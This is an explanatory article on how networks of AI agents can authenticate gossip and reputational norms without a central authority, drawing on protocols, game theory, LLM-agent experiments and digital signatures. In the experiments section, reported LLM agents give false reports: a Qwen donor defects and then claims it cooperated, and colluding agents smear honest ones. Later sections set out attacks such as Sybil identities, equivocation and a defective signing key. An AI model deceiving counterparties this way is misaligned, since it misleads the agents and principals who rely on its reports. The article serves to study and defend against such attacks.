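# Authenticating the source of gossip and norms in agent networks without a central authority

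## Gossip, norms and what a central authority does

In a network of software agents, gossip is a message in which one agent reports on or judges a third agent outside the exchange. An agent here is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the result. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies mostly run agents internally or on narrow customer-facing tasks, but that some agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. In those dealings, there may be no authority over both sides, and an agent's only evidence about the other side can be what third parties say.

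A hypothetical market has 100 trading agents, each apparently working for a different principal, and no company runs it. One agent, Ada, is about to buy a data set from Bo, an agent it has never traded with. A third agent, Cy, sends Ada a message saying that Bo took payment from a buyer and did not deliver. Cy may have been that buyer, or it may be repeating a message from another agent. Ada has to decide whether to pay Bo.

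If enough agents hear such messages, Bo acquires a reputation, which is what others believe about an agent based on reports of its past conduct. They may hold this belief as a score or in words. Reputation makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which agents help those who are known to have helped others. Ada can then treat Bo well or badly for what Bo did to someone else, even if Ada and Bo will never meet again.

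A norm is a rule that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, for example that sellers deliver what buyers have paid for. Researchers who model reputation often mean something narrower, a rule for deciding who counts as good. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) considers an observer who watches a donor help or refuse a recipient whose standing is good or bad. A norm in that paper is a set of four probabilities, one for each case, that the observer will call the donor good. Under the simplest such norm, the probability is 1 for helping and 0 for refusing, whatever the recipient's standing. If the two values for recipients in bad standing are swapped, an agent can keep its good name only by refusing to help them, so gossip about one agent has consequences for everyone who trades with it.

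### The networking sense of the word

Network engineers use "gossip" for a way of moving any kind of data. In a gossip protocol, each node repeatedly passes what it knows to a few peers, with no central server. The classic work comes from Xerox, where engineers had to keep copies of a name directory consistent across several hundred servers. Their existing method could generate 90,000 mail messages a night for a part of the directory stored at 300 sites, enough to break mail and file transfer across the network. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; first presented in 1987) proposed methods modelled on epidemics instead.

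In anti-entropy, every site regularly picks another at random, and the two compare databases and resolve any differences. In rumour mongering, a site that receives something new keeps passing it to random sites until it has contacted too many that already have it. Anti-entropy reaches everyone eventually. If each informed site contacts one random site per round, the expected number of rounds is $\log_2 n + \ln n$ plus a constant, or about 11 plus the constant for 100 agents. Rumour mongering needs less traffic but can leave some sites out. If a site stops spreading an item with probability $1/k$ each time it contacts one that already has it, the model predicts that 20 per cent of sites never receive the item at $k = 1$, and 6 per cent at $k = 2$. In the market of 100 agents, 20 agents at $k = 1$, or 6 at $k = 2$, would keep paying Bo because the news had not reached them.

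Corrections are harder to spread than news. If one site deletes an entry, other sites send back their copies and restore it. Xerox's remedy was the "death certificate", a dated notice of deletion that spreads like any other entry and cancels the old copies it meets. Similarly, if Cy withdraws its complaint about Bo, the withdrawal has to spread as a separate message to every agent that the complaint reached.

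The scheme assumes that sites are honest. When two versions of an entry differ, sites keep the one with the later timestamp, so a single dishonest site could overwrite a true entry everywhere by giving a false one a later timestamp. In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) propose gossip protocols as an extra layer of communication among AI agents. They concede that these protocols pass on false or malicious data without checking it, and they call a secure version an open research problem. Agents can use a gossip protocol to spread gossip in the social sense, but they can just as well message one another directly or post complaints where all can read them.

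### Early research on reputation and ostracism

Research on gossip in the social sense developed separately, through simulations of societies of agents. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) compared agents that respected a norm with agents that cheated. Without communication, the norm-followers ended with an average strength of 3,764 and the cheaters with 5,973. When the norm-followers could exchange information about who cheated, the gap nearly closed, at 4,734 against 4,968. Conte and Paolucci's *Reputation in Artificial Societies* (2002) distinguished image, an agent's own evaluation of another, from reputation, the evaluation that circulates. A Spanish group, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, studied enforcement. *Friends No More* simulated agents that ostracised norm-breakers. Complete ostracism was not always possible, but the number of victims fell substantially. The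 group's 2009 paper, *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, presented a fuller model in which an agent can reach a trading partner only through a chain of neighbours, and any neighbour can refuse to let a known violator through. Nobody orders the exclusion, which increases gradually as more neighbours learn what the violator did.

### Reports, judgements and normative claims

Cy could put its complaint to Ada in several ways, and they differ in what Ada can do with them.

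"Bo took payment and did not deliver" is a factual report about an event, so Ada can in principle check it against a payment record or a second witness. The enforcement scheme of Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues relies on such reports. They meant it for norms that everyone knows and whose observance can be tested objectively, such as a 100-megabyte limit on shared files. An agent that receives a complaint can ask for a copy of the transaction, which both sides have signed.

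"Bo is untrustworthy" is a judgement. Two honest agents may see the same late delivery and judge Bo differently, and no record will settle which is right. Much gossip mixes judgement with report. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built and tested ALIGN, a system for language-model agents, in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In ALIGN, the agent that witnessed an action broadcasts a message in one of five graded tones, so listeners learn both what happened and what the witness thinks of it.

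Other designs pass on only the judgement, without its source or the reason for it. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), each simulated agent holds an opinion of every other agent, scored from −1 to 1, and gossips by averaging its opinions with those of nearby agents. Suppose Cy's opinion of Bo is −1, while Ada and two neighbours have no opinion of him, which counts as 0. After one exchange among the four, Ada's opinion of Bo is −0.25. That number doesn't record Cy as the source or the undelivered data set as the reason, so Ada can't check either.

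"We do not deal with anyone who deals with Bo" is a normative claim. It states a rule, so nothing Bo did in the past could confirm it. It is true if the other agents follow the rule and expect Ada to follow it too. The evidence for it is therefore how many agents do both, and Ada should question whom "we" includes. An invented norm can also harm more agents than an invented report, because an agent that believes the norm will shun all of Bo's partners as well as Bo.

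Any of these messages can be phrased as hearsay, such as "everyone says that Bo cheats". *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) describes this as reputation in the full sense, a belief that an evaluation is going round, with no identified set of agents behind it. Whoever passes it on vouches only that the talk exists. *Repage* points out that a liar does best to use this form, because it carries no responsibility for the content. So Ada could prove that Cy wrote the message and still have nobody who vouches for the accusation. Refusing all hearsay can also cause problems. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) cites a 2008 simulation by Pinyol and colleagues in which agents passed on only their own evaluations, and information about others soon stopped circulating.

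### What a central authority supplies

Buyers on a site like eBay report to the company, which computes a score, and mostly do not gossip with one another. Giardini and colleagues call this arrangement "centralized image". The company also issues identities, controls who enters, keeps one shared record, settles disputes and punishes. The market of 100 agents has nobody to do any of this.

An account links this month's trades to last month's, and often to a bank account or legal name. Without an issuer, "Bo" is just a name the agent chose for itself, and an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name, a practice called whitewashing. Other agents also can't threaten Bo the way an employer threatens staff. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities are transient.

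Controlling entry is a separate job from identifying applicants, because an operator may know who an applicant is and still turn it away, or allow each person only one account. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues write that an open system has no easy control over who joins. One party could then run thirty of the hundred agents in a Sybil attack, and Ada might mistake their complaints about Bo for the opinion of nearly a third of the market.

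The shared record matters because every participant reads the same one. Without it, each agent knows only its own trades and what it happens to hear, so Cy can tell Ada that Bo cheats and tell another agent that Bo is reliable. This is equivocation, which means telling different parties conflicting things while appearing to tell them all the same thing. The listeners will not notice unless they compare messages. Research prototypes often reintroduce a shared record. In ALIGN, all agents read one public log of gossip. Wu varies how far opinions travel, from nowhere to the whole population, but the simulation computes the reputation that affects an agent's reward by averaging everyone's opinions. Results from such set-ups apply to an ungoverned network only if something else there can supply the log or the average.

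Bo may also reply that the data set did arrive. An operator can hear both sides and settle the dispute, whereas independent agents each reach their own verdict and may disagree indefinitely. An operator can also suspend Bo or refund the buyer. The agents' main sanction is to stop trading with Bo, and Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues show that this achieves little in the worst case. If every agent avoids those it knows to have broken the norm, each pair of agents can have at most one violation between them. For 100 agents the ceiling is still $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ violations, and Bo alone could cheat each of the other 99 once. Under certain conditions the ceiling drops to the number of links in the network, but only if agents also report violations and stop helping violators find partners.

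However, a central operator does not ensure that reports are honest. Giardini and colleagues note that many users of rating sites never leave feedback, and that those who do lean towards praise. Sabater and colleagues describe eBay as prone to a "courtesy" equilibrium, in which users rate each other generously and so weaken ratings as a deterrent. The company can see which accounts posted the praise, but not their reasons for posting it.

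Authority also comes in degrees. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central governing body, where distrust is the default. A system can also mix central and decentralised parts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course text *Cooperative Infrastructure* describes agent IDs that governments might provide and that agents would then use to decide for themselves whom to avoid. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues considered even a public key infrastructure, the usual system for tying cryptographic keys to their owners, too centralised for their purpose, so they chose a web of trust, in which participants vouch for one another's keys. Ada must still accept some party, key or record without further proof. This is her trust root, and where there is no central authority,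 Cy may have a different one.

### Five questions about Cy's message

Before acting on what Cy sent, Ada would want to know the following.

1. **Who said it?** Establishing which party first made a statement is source authentication. A message that bears Cy's name could come from one of Bo's competitors.
2. **Who passed it on?** If Cy is repeating another agent's complaint, Ada needs its provenance, the record of where a statement began and who passed it on or changed it. "Bo delivered late" can turn into "Bo did not deliver" within a few retellings. ALIGN avoids this difficulty by design, since the witness broadcasts to everyone and there are no relays.
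3. **Is it supported?** Cy might enclose an attestation, a signed statement by one party about a fact or about another party. One from a payment service could show that money reached Bo, though not that the data set failed to arrive.
4. **How many separate parties say it?** Ten agents with the same complaint may act for ten principals or for one. Deceit need not come into it. Copies of a single program share its flaws, as Reid and colleagues point out, so ten copies can make the same mistake about Bo in good faith.
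5. **Why do they say it?** Cy may sell data sets too. A message can be authentic, first-hand and from an independent party, and still be a lie meant to win over Bo's customers.

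## How gossip keeps a norm in force, and when false gossip pays

### The donation game

Gossip can make Bo deliver only if Bo loses more from a bad report than it gains by cheating. Zhu and colleagues work out when this holds in the repeated donation game, a standard model of indirect reciprocity. In each round, two agents meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit $b$ at a smaller cost $c$ to itself, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. Agents alternate between the two roles, and no pair meets twice. Agents value a payoff one round from now at $\gamma$ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

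All agents would be better off if everyone helped. But the recipient will never meet the donor again, so it can't return the help. A self-interested donor will therefore help only if helping changes how other agents treat it later.

Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. Nobody the donor meets later can know about it, so helping lowers the donor's payoff by $c$ and brings no benefit. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is then for all agents to refuse to help. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain at any point in the game by changing its strategy alone.

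Now suppose that each recipient broadcasts what its donor did, and that all agents follow one norm: help any recipient whom nobody has ever reported for refusing, and refuse the others forever. An agent that keeps to the norm alternately pays $c$ and receives $b$. Starting from a turn as donor, this is worth

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

An agent that refuses saves $c$ today, but nobody helps it again, so it earns 0 from then on. Helping is at least as good as refusing if $\gamma b \geq c$, which means $\gamma \geq c/b$. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues use $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, so $\gamma$ has to be at least 0.2.

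This shows that gossip can sustain the norm, but not that it will, because universal refusal is still an equilibrium. If every donor refuses to help regardless of the gossip about a recipient, an agent that helps loses $c$ and gains nothing from its good name.

The cooperative equilibrium also assumes that recipients report truthfully, but the proof's justification for this is weak. A recipient's report doesn't affect its own payoff, because it will never meet that donor again and other agents judge it only by its own gifts. Any private benefit from a false report, however small, would therefore give it a reason to lie.

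Finally, the game must have no known last round, because a donor in that round would have nothing to lose by refusing. Everyone can foresee this, so the donor in the round before has nothing to lose either, and so on back to the first round. If a principal launches an agent for one purchase and then shuts it down, the agent is in its last round from the beginning.

### How many wrong reports the norm can survive

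Permanent exclusion works badly when reports can be wrong. If each report has a 5 per cent chance of stating the opposite of what happened, then after 18 donations about 60 per cent of the agents that always help will have a false report against them. Under the norm above, nobody will help them again.

A milder norm does better. The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from Zhu and colleagues. Each report states the opposite of the truth with probability $\varepsilon$. Other agents refuse an agent with a bad report only once, on its next turn as recipient, and nobody holds such a justified refusal against the donor. An agent that helps now has a good report next round with probability $1-\varepsilon$. An agent that refuses without justification still gets a good report with probability $\varepsilon$, by mistake. Helping is worth its cost if

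$$\gamma(1-\varepsilon)b - \gamma\varepsilon b \geq c, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \geq \frac{c}{b(1-2\varepsilon)}.$$

If $c = 1$ and $b = 4$, cooperation requires $\gamma$ to be at least 0.25 when all reports are correct. The threshold rises to 0.31 if one report in ten is wrong and to 0.5 if one in four is. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1, cooperation is impossible once $\varepsilon$, the share of wrong reports, exceeds 0.375. Reports that are right 60 per cent of the time still carry some information about who helped, but too little to make helping worthwhile.

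The arithmetic is the same whether a report is false because of a mistake, a change in retelling or a lie. But liars can aim their false reports at one agent, while mistakes are spread across everyone. If agents can complain about deals they took no part in, a few liars could make nearly every report about Bo false while the average error rate across the market stays low. Bo would then have no reason to deliver, even though the norm would still work for everyone else.

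The calculation also assumes that all agents read the same reports. Agents with private opinions can disagree, and their disagreement damages reputations. If Ada refuses to deal with Bo because she has heard that he cheats, an onlooker who thinks well of Bo will think worse of Ada. Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin modelled in 2024 how much gossip would remove such disagreement. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) restates their model. Agents first observe one another privately, then at intervals each consults a random peer and adopts that peer's view of a donor. If the gossip period $\tau$ is zero, agents rely only on their own observations. As $\tau$ grows, their opinions approach those that a shared public record would give.

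Kawakatsu and colleagues derived a critical length $\tau^*$ for the gossip period. According to Neuroscience News, if gossip runs long enough, discriminators, the agents that help only those in good standing, can outcompete both those that always help and those that never do. Gossip has to run longer if it contains random noise. Deliberately biased gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on how much gossip there is and whether the bias is positive or negative. False gossip can help in this model because gossip works by producing agreement, and agents who copy a peer's opinion come to agree whether or not the opinion is true.

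Accuracy matters more in other models. Giardini and Vilone (2016) found in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* that cooperation needs a large quantity of gossip, and that dividing agents into groups can reduce the effect of transmission errors. In a simulation by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, agents choose among six strategies for exchanging gossip. Fear of becoming the subject of gossip deterred selfishness, but cooperation thrived only when the information was accurate (Stanford University, 2024).

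### How far gossip should travel

More gossip can mean more rounds of it or a wider audience. Wu and Silva compared private, local and population-wide sharing of opinions in two games played by agents that learned by trial and error. Reputation fed directly into an agent's reward, so having a good reputation was rewarding in itself.

In a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent always does better by defecting but everyone is worse off if all defect, agents learned to defect when they had no reputations but cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds when they did. How far opinions travelled made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip added little because each agent saw four others act in every round, and so had soon observed most of the population of 15 directly.

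How far opinions spread mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Without reputations, agents stripped the patches and had an average return of about 50, compared with more than 110 in every version with reputations. The further opinions spread, the longer the apples lasted. Agents were most accurate at aiming the beam at those with bad reputations when every agent heard every opinion.

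However, sharing opinions with everyone also made returns less equal. Wu and Silva suggest this was probably because every other agent could then recognise an agent with a bad reputation and remove it repeatedly, leaving it little chance to recover. Sharing only with neighbours kept most of the benefit without making returns less equal. The agents in their model always shared their true opinions. If some could lie, a single false accusation would have the most effect when shared with everyone.

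### Why an agent would lie

A recipient in the donation game gains nothing by lying, but Cy could gain if it competes with Bo. Suppose that a false complaint earns Cy $g$, that other agents catch the lie and trace it to Cy with probability $p$, and that Cy then loses trade worth $L$. Cy gains on average from lying whenever $g > pL$. If nobody can establish who started the complaint, $p$ is close to zero and almost any gain makes lying worthwhile. Proof that Cy wrote the message raises $p$ only if somebody can also find out that the message was false.

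Rivalry is one of several motives for misleading others. An agent might also praise an undeserving ally, deny its own misconduct, or keep a true complaint to itself. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as an easy way to punish free riders that becomes risky if the target finds out who gossiped. Authentication therefore deters honest witnesses as well as liars, unless something protects the witnesses.

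A false accusation can become true if someone acts on it. If Ada believes Bo cheats, she may withhold her payment. Bo then withholds the data, and Ada has a genuine complaint to pass on.

Many early models of reputation could not represent false gossip because they updated everyone's score immediately after each game. *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (Seki and Nakamaru, 2016) adds separate gossip sessions between games, in which some players deliberately start false gossip.

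*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) examines how listeners should treat a gossiper whose motives they suspect. Its simulation has 200 agents that initially cooperate about half the time. In some runs all gossipers tell the truth, and in others they always say that the target defected. When listeners believed all gossip, truthful gossip kept cooperation near its starting level and always-negative gossip destroyed it.

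Listeners in other runs tried to guess the gossiper's motive. Some kept a single reputation for each agent and stopped cooperating with anyone they took for a liar. When gossip was always negative, this destroyed cooperation even if listeners guessed right only some of the time, because they punished more and more partners. Others kept separate records of how each agent behaved as a partner and how reliable its gossip was. If they always recognised the liars, they ignored the gossip and relied on their own dealings, and cooperation stayed at its initial level. On this evidence, Ada should discount what Cy says about Bo but keep trading with Cy as long as Cy delivers.

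The single record did better in one case, when gossip was truthful and listeners mostly recognised this. Listeners rewarded the gossipers with more cooperation, which rose to 100 per cent, while separate records only preserved the starting level. The simulation gives listeners a fixed chance of reading motives correctly, without modelling how they do it. A record of Cy's reliability as a gossiper is useful only if Ada can tell, over time, which messages come from Cy.

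### Do language-model agents catch false reports?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models behave as the theory of the donation game predicts. Nine agents played 36 rounds with $\gamma = 0.99$. Their prompts told them to maximise their own long-run payoff and, in the main version, that the game would continue indefinitely. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each agent was a donor only four times. Zhu and colleagues ran each set-up five times with each of eight models, all from 2024 or 2025. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which donors helped.

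| Model | No gossip | Gossip in words | 0/1 signal, agreed meaning | 0/1 signal, no agreed meaning | Gossip in words, plus donors' reports on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 |
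| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, but all eight helped in most rounds with it. The rates with gossip are imprecise because there were only five runs; Gemini's was 60 per cent, with a standard error of 22 percentage points.

The better reasoners also responded to the value of the future roughly as the theory predicts. When Zhu and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner stopped helping and o4-mini helped in 1 per cent of rounds. At 0.5 they helped in 80 and 97 per cent of rounds respectively. GPT-4o Mini helped in every round at both values. It also helped in 96 per cent of rounds when there was gossip and the game had a known end, where the theory predicts no cooperation. Its cooperation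 is therefore weak evidence that reputation caused it to help.

A second test resembles Ada's market more closely. Six sellers chose between high and low quality, and six buyers reviewed them in public. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11 per cent without reviews to 99 per cent with them. With o4-mini, it rose only from 82 to 83 per cent.

The 0/1 columns, which cover runs where a recipient could post only a single digit, show how much gossip depends on shared understanding. When the prompt said that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini's agents almost always helped. Without that convention, they helped 20 per cent of the time. One donor refused because it reasoned that signals with no agreed meaning could not bring it any future benefit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ALIGN's success may be partly due to the meanings that the models learned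 in training for words such as "criticism".

Some agents made false reports without being told to. A Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor for cooperating when he had just refused. A Qwen agent accused a donor of defecting when he had just helped it, and advised everyone not to cooperate with him. Many reports were also lenient. In a variant where both agents in a pair act at once, reasoning models used a negative tone for only 43 per cent of the defections they saw, and chat models for 38 per cent.

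To test deliberate lying, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised the honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars. The honest agents compared the public reports with their own experience, discounted invented criticism and stopped helping the pair. The difference in earnings doesn't show how much the liars reduced the honest agents' earnings, because the honest agents could earn more than the liars and still earn less than they would have without them.

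Letting donors report on their own conduct did more harm in some cases. The donor's report could now contradict the recipient's, and listeners had no record to check them against. Cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with LLaMA, from 73 to 22 with Kimi and from 69 to 0 with Qwen. One Qwen donor refused to cooperate and then reported that it had, reasoning that the recipient would contradict it but later agents wouldn't know whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation with most models, and cooperation did stay above 70 per cent with the other five. But with LLaMA, Kimi and Qwen, letting donors answer accusations with lies undid most of what gossip had achieved.

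These tests also left out most of the difficulties of an open network. Each entry in ALIGN's log includes the round and the name of the witness, which is always the agent that was there. A liar can't post under another agent's name, invent a deal or use multiple accounts. The tests therefore show only that ALIGN resists lies told by known agents about real encounters.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system that adds a sanction by letting agents cut ties with one another. Each agent judges others from direct encounters and gossip, then decides which ties to keep. In three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and an investment game, cooperation lasted with RepuNet but collapsed when it was removed. Cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated exploitative ones. The agents preferred to pass on praise,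 whereas people tend to pass on negative gossip. In the market, that preference would leave many of Bo's failures unreported.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so it is a weaker test of whether selfish ones would cooperate. Each RepuNet agent stores five things about another agent: its identity, the setting, its role there, a verdict in words and a score from −1 to 1. It doesn't record who supplied the gossip behind the verdict. If Ada's agent later found out that Cy had lied, it couldn't tell from the stored record which of its opinions to revise.

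### Gossip among agents in the wild

Moltbook is a public forum, modelled on Reddit, whose account holders are AI agents. Nobody had designed these agents to enforce a norm. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared the forum's first seven weeks with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for people. In random samples of 1,500 posts from each site, 13.8 per cent of PTT posts were gossip, compared with 2.3 per cent of Moltbook posts, or 5.3 per cent after removing machine-generated token posts. These figures exclude talk about human celebrities. Most of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and 22 per cent was about their own human operators.

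Agents and humans differed more in their replies. When an early reply agreed with the original judgement, no later reply challenged it in 83.6 per cent of agent threads, compared with 44.7 per cent of human threads. Challenges were still much rarer among agents when Hua and colleagues cut all threads to the same number of replies, so thread length doesn't explain the gap.

These percentages come from 55 agent threads and 150 human threads, all coded by language models. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the models on whether a reply aligned or challenged. After Hua and colleagues corrected for the measured errors, human threads were still 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely as agent threads to contain a challenge, but the difference per reply could have been zero. Nearly half of the coded Moltbook replies were spam, advertisements, deleted comments or otherwise off topic. The two sites also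 differ in language and subject matter, and some of the agents may run on the same family of models as the coder, in which case the coder could miss the same things they do.

If the thread-level result holds, it fits poorly with ALIGN's account, in which agents check reports against one another. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of agents had different things at stake. ALIGN's agents lost payoff when they helped the wrong partner, and their prompts told them to judge whom to trust and to avoid exploitation. An agent on Moltbook can agree with an accusation without losing anything, and may know nothing about the target. An unchallenged thread doesn't prove that readers believed the accusation. Still, a liar whose first reply comes from an accomplice or its own second account would face less resistance on Moltbook than the ALIGN experiments suggest.

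When agents on Moltbook gossiped about other agents, they supported 37 per cent of their judgements with a quotation, screenshot, log or similar document, compared with 9 per cent in the human gossip about peers. Hua and colleagues don't attribute this gap to a difference between agents and people, because nearly all of the human cases came from a board about relationships, where posters describe what they saw themselves. Bare hearsay accounted for 1 per cent or less on both sites.

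### What unverifiable talk can achieve

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Most gossip is cheap talk. In *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, Wolitzky (2015) asks when communication can achieve everything that would be possible if all conduct were public. The agents in the study deal only with their neighbours and can't see what happens in other relationships.

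With cheap talk alone, the network has to be 2-connected, which means that no single agent can stop information from passing between two others. A ring meets this condition because messages can travel in both directions. A star does not, because everyone communicates through one hub, which can suppress any complaint about itself. Similarly, Bo can stop Cy from telling Ada that Bo cheated, unless Cy can reach Ada by another route. But 2-connectedness only protects against one obstructing agent. Two conspirators on opposite sides of a ring could cut it in half, and so could one party with two identities.

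Wolitzky's main result is that agents on any network can do as well as they would with public information if they can also pass tokens to their neighbours. The tokens are interchangeable, and Wolitzky compares them to some models of money. Unlike a message, a token must be held before it can be passed on, so its transfer can carry information that words alone could not. This only works if agents can't forge or duplicate tokens. Software agents can easily copy data, so something has to prevent this, and a central bank or a shared ledger would bring back part of the central authority the network was supposed to avoid.

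Joyee Deb's *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (2020) drops even the assumption that names are reliable. Players from two communities meet at random to play a game. They can't recognise one another, and they see only the outcomes of their own games. Before each game, a player may announce a name, which its partner cannot verify. Deb proves that if players are patient enough, they can still sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone.

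Players can keep a norm in force without third-party punishment if the victim holds the cheat's whole community responsible and punishes all of its members. In a market, a buyer cheated by a seller named Bo would punish every seller. The buyer wouldn't have to prove who Bo is, but would also punish honest sellers for what Bo did.

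## What a digital signature proves about a message

A digital signature ties a message to a key that only one party should hold, unlike the names in Deb's model, which can't be verified. Habiba and Khan suggest signatures as a possible safeguard for gossip among AI agents, along with notes on where each item came from and how confident its source is.

### Signing and checking

Cy generates a pair of keys: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. To sign a message, Cy first runs it through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called its hash. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Cy then combines the hash with its private key to make the signature. Ada hashes the text she received and uses Cy's public key to test whether the signature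 matches that hash.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, shows how one key can check what the other has made. Let Cy's public key be the pair (33, 3) and its private key 7. If the message has the hash 5, Cy raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. Ada computes

$$14^3 \bmod 33 = 5,$$

which matches the hash. If someone alters the message so that its hash becomes 6, the check fails. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so the scheme is only as safe as factoring is hard. A real RSA key of 3,072 bits contains a number of about 925 digits. Nobody has proved that factoring such numbers must be hard.

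Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), require that no dishonest party can forge an honest party's signature and that anyone can check a signature. They note that the first requirement can never hold absolutely, because a signature is only data that a forger might guess, but a good scheme makes the chance negligible. The first requirement covers only honest parties' signatures. A dishonest agent can share its private key with accomplices or publish a defective public key. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, a protocol for messages that carry evidence between AI agents, describes such a defective key for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. With that key, one forged signature passes verification for every message, and many software libraries fail to reject the key. An agent that registered it could disown anything it had signed.

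A valid signature therefore shows Ada that someone with Cy's private key signed exactly this text, but not who controls the key or whether the text is true.

Ada and Cy could instead authenticate messages with a shared secret. Ada would then know that a message came from Cy, but she couldn't prove it to anyone else, because she could have produced the message herself. If Cy signs a complaint and Ada passes it on, a fourth agent, Dee, can check that it came from Cy even if Dee doesn't trust Ada.

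### What the signed text has to contain

A signature protects only the text it covers. If Cy signs "Bo took payment and did not deliver" and leaves the rest to the surrounding conversation, other agents can present the statement in a different context. The table lists what Cy should put in the signed text.

| Part of the text | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Subject, identified by public key | Another seller may also use the name Bo and get the blame |
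| Event, such as non-delivery of order 81 | Nobody can look up the trade, and one failure can pass for several |
| Time | A rival can present a settled complaint as new, and nobody can tell whether a withdrawal came before or after it |
| Audience | Ada can forward a message meant for one group to another group with different rules |
| Kind of statement | A signed receipt for a complaint can pass for the complaint itself |
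| Serial number | Copies of one complaint can pass for separate complaints |

The audience matters most for normative claims, because a signed norm has to define whom "we" includes.

The kind of statement matters because agents sign for different reasons. In one algorithm by Lamport and colleagues, a signature only acknowledges that the signer received a message. PCM adds a fixed label to each kind of object before signing, so nobody can pass off a signed permission as a signed message.

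The time is only Cy's claim, and Cy can backdate it. In PCM, a service outside the agent's control holds the keys and sets the time, so Ada would have to trust whoever runs that service for Cy.

Even a complete text can mean different things to two programs. Ghosh gives the example of the network address 0127.0.0.1, which one common program reads as 127.0.0.1 and another as 87.0.0.1. Cy could use such an address to tell Ada and Dee different things under a single valid signature. PCM prescribes an exact encoding and treats a claim as unproven if standard programs disagree about an address in it. Gossip in ordinary sentences has no comparable safeguard, and two language models may interpret the same sentence differently.

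### Replay

A copied signature is as valid as the original, so an attacker can resend an old message without forging anything. The usual defence is to sign a timestamp and a nonce, a random number that the sender uses only once. By default, a PCM receiver rejects any message dated more than 300 seconds from its own clock. It also stores recent nonces and rejects repeats. If a restart erases the stored nonces, the receiver rejects everything signed before the restart.

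These rules suit instructions such as "refund $120", which should take effect once, but gossip has to be repeated to spread. In the market of 100 agents, a complaint needs at least about 11 rounds to reach everyone. If each round takes a minute, the five-minute limit would stop it before then. Agents that relay gossip should accept old copies and repeats, but count all copies with the same signer and serial number as one complaint.

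### Agreeing on what Cy said

Without an operator's record, agents must exchange messages to end up with the same reports, and some may lie about what they heard. Lamport and colleagues describe this problem as one of generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. A commander sends an order to the others. All loyal generals must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

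Suppose Cy takes the commander's place and sends Ada and Dee a verdict on Bo, either "avoid" or "trade". One of the three may be a liar. Ada hears "avoid" from Cy, but Dee tells her that Cy said "trade". Either Cy sent them different verdicts, or Dee is lying about what Cy said.

- Cy is honest and sent "avoid" to both, and Dee is lying. Ada must then avoid Bo, because an honest Cy told her to.
- Cy is lying. It sent "avoid" to Ada and "trade" to Dee, who truthfully repeats what it heard.

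Ada receives the same messages in both cases, so it must avoid Bo in both. Dee heard "trade" from Cy and "avoid" from Ada, so by the same reasoning it must trade. If Cy is the liar, the two honest agents therefore do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often mislead, but a rigorous proof confirms that no exchange of unsigned messages can solve the problem for three agents.

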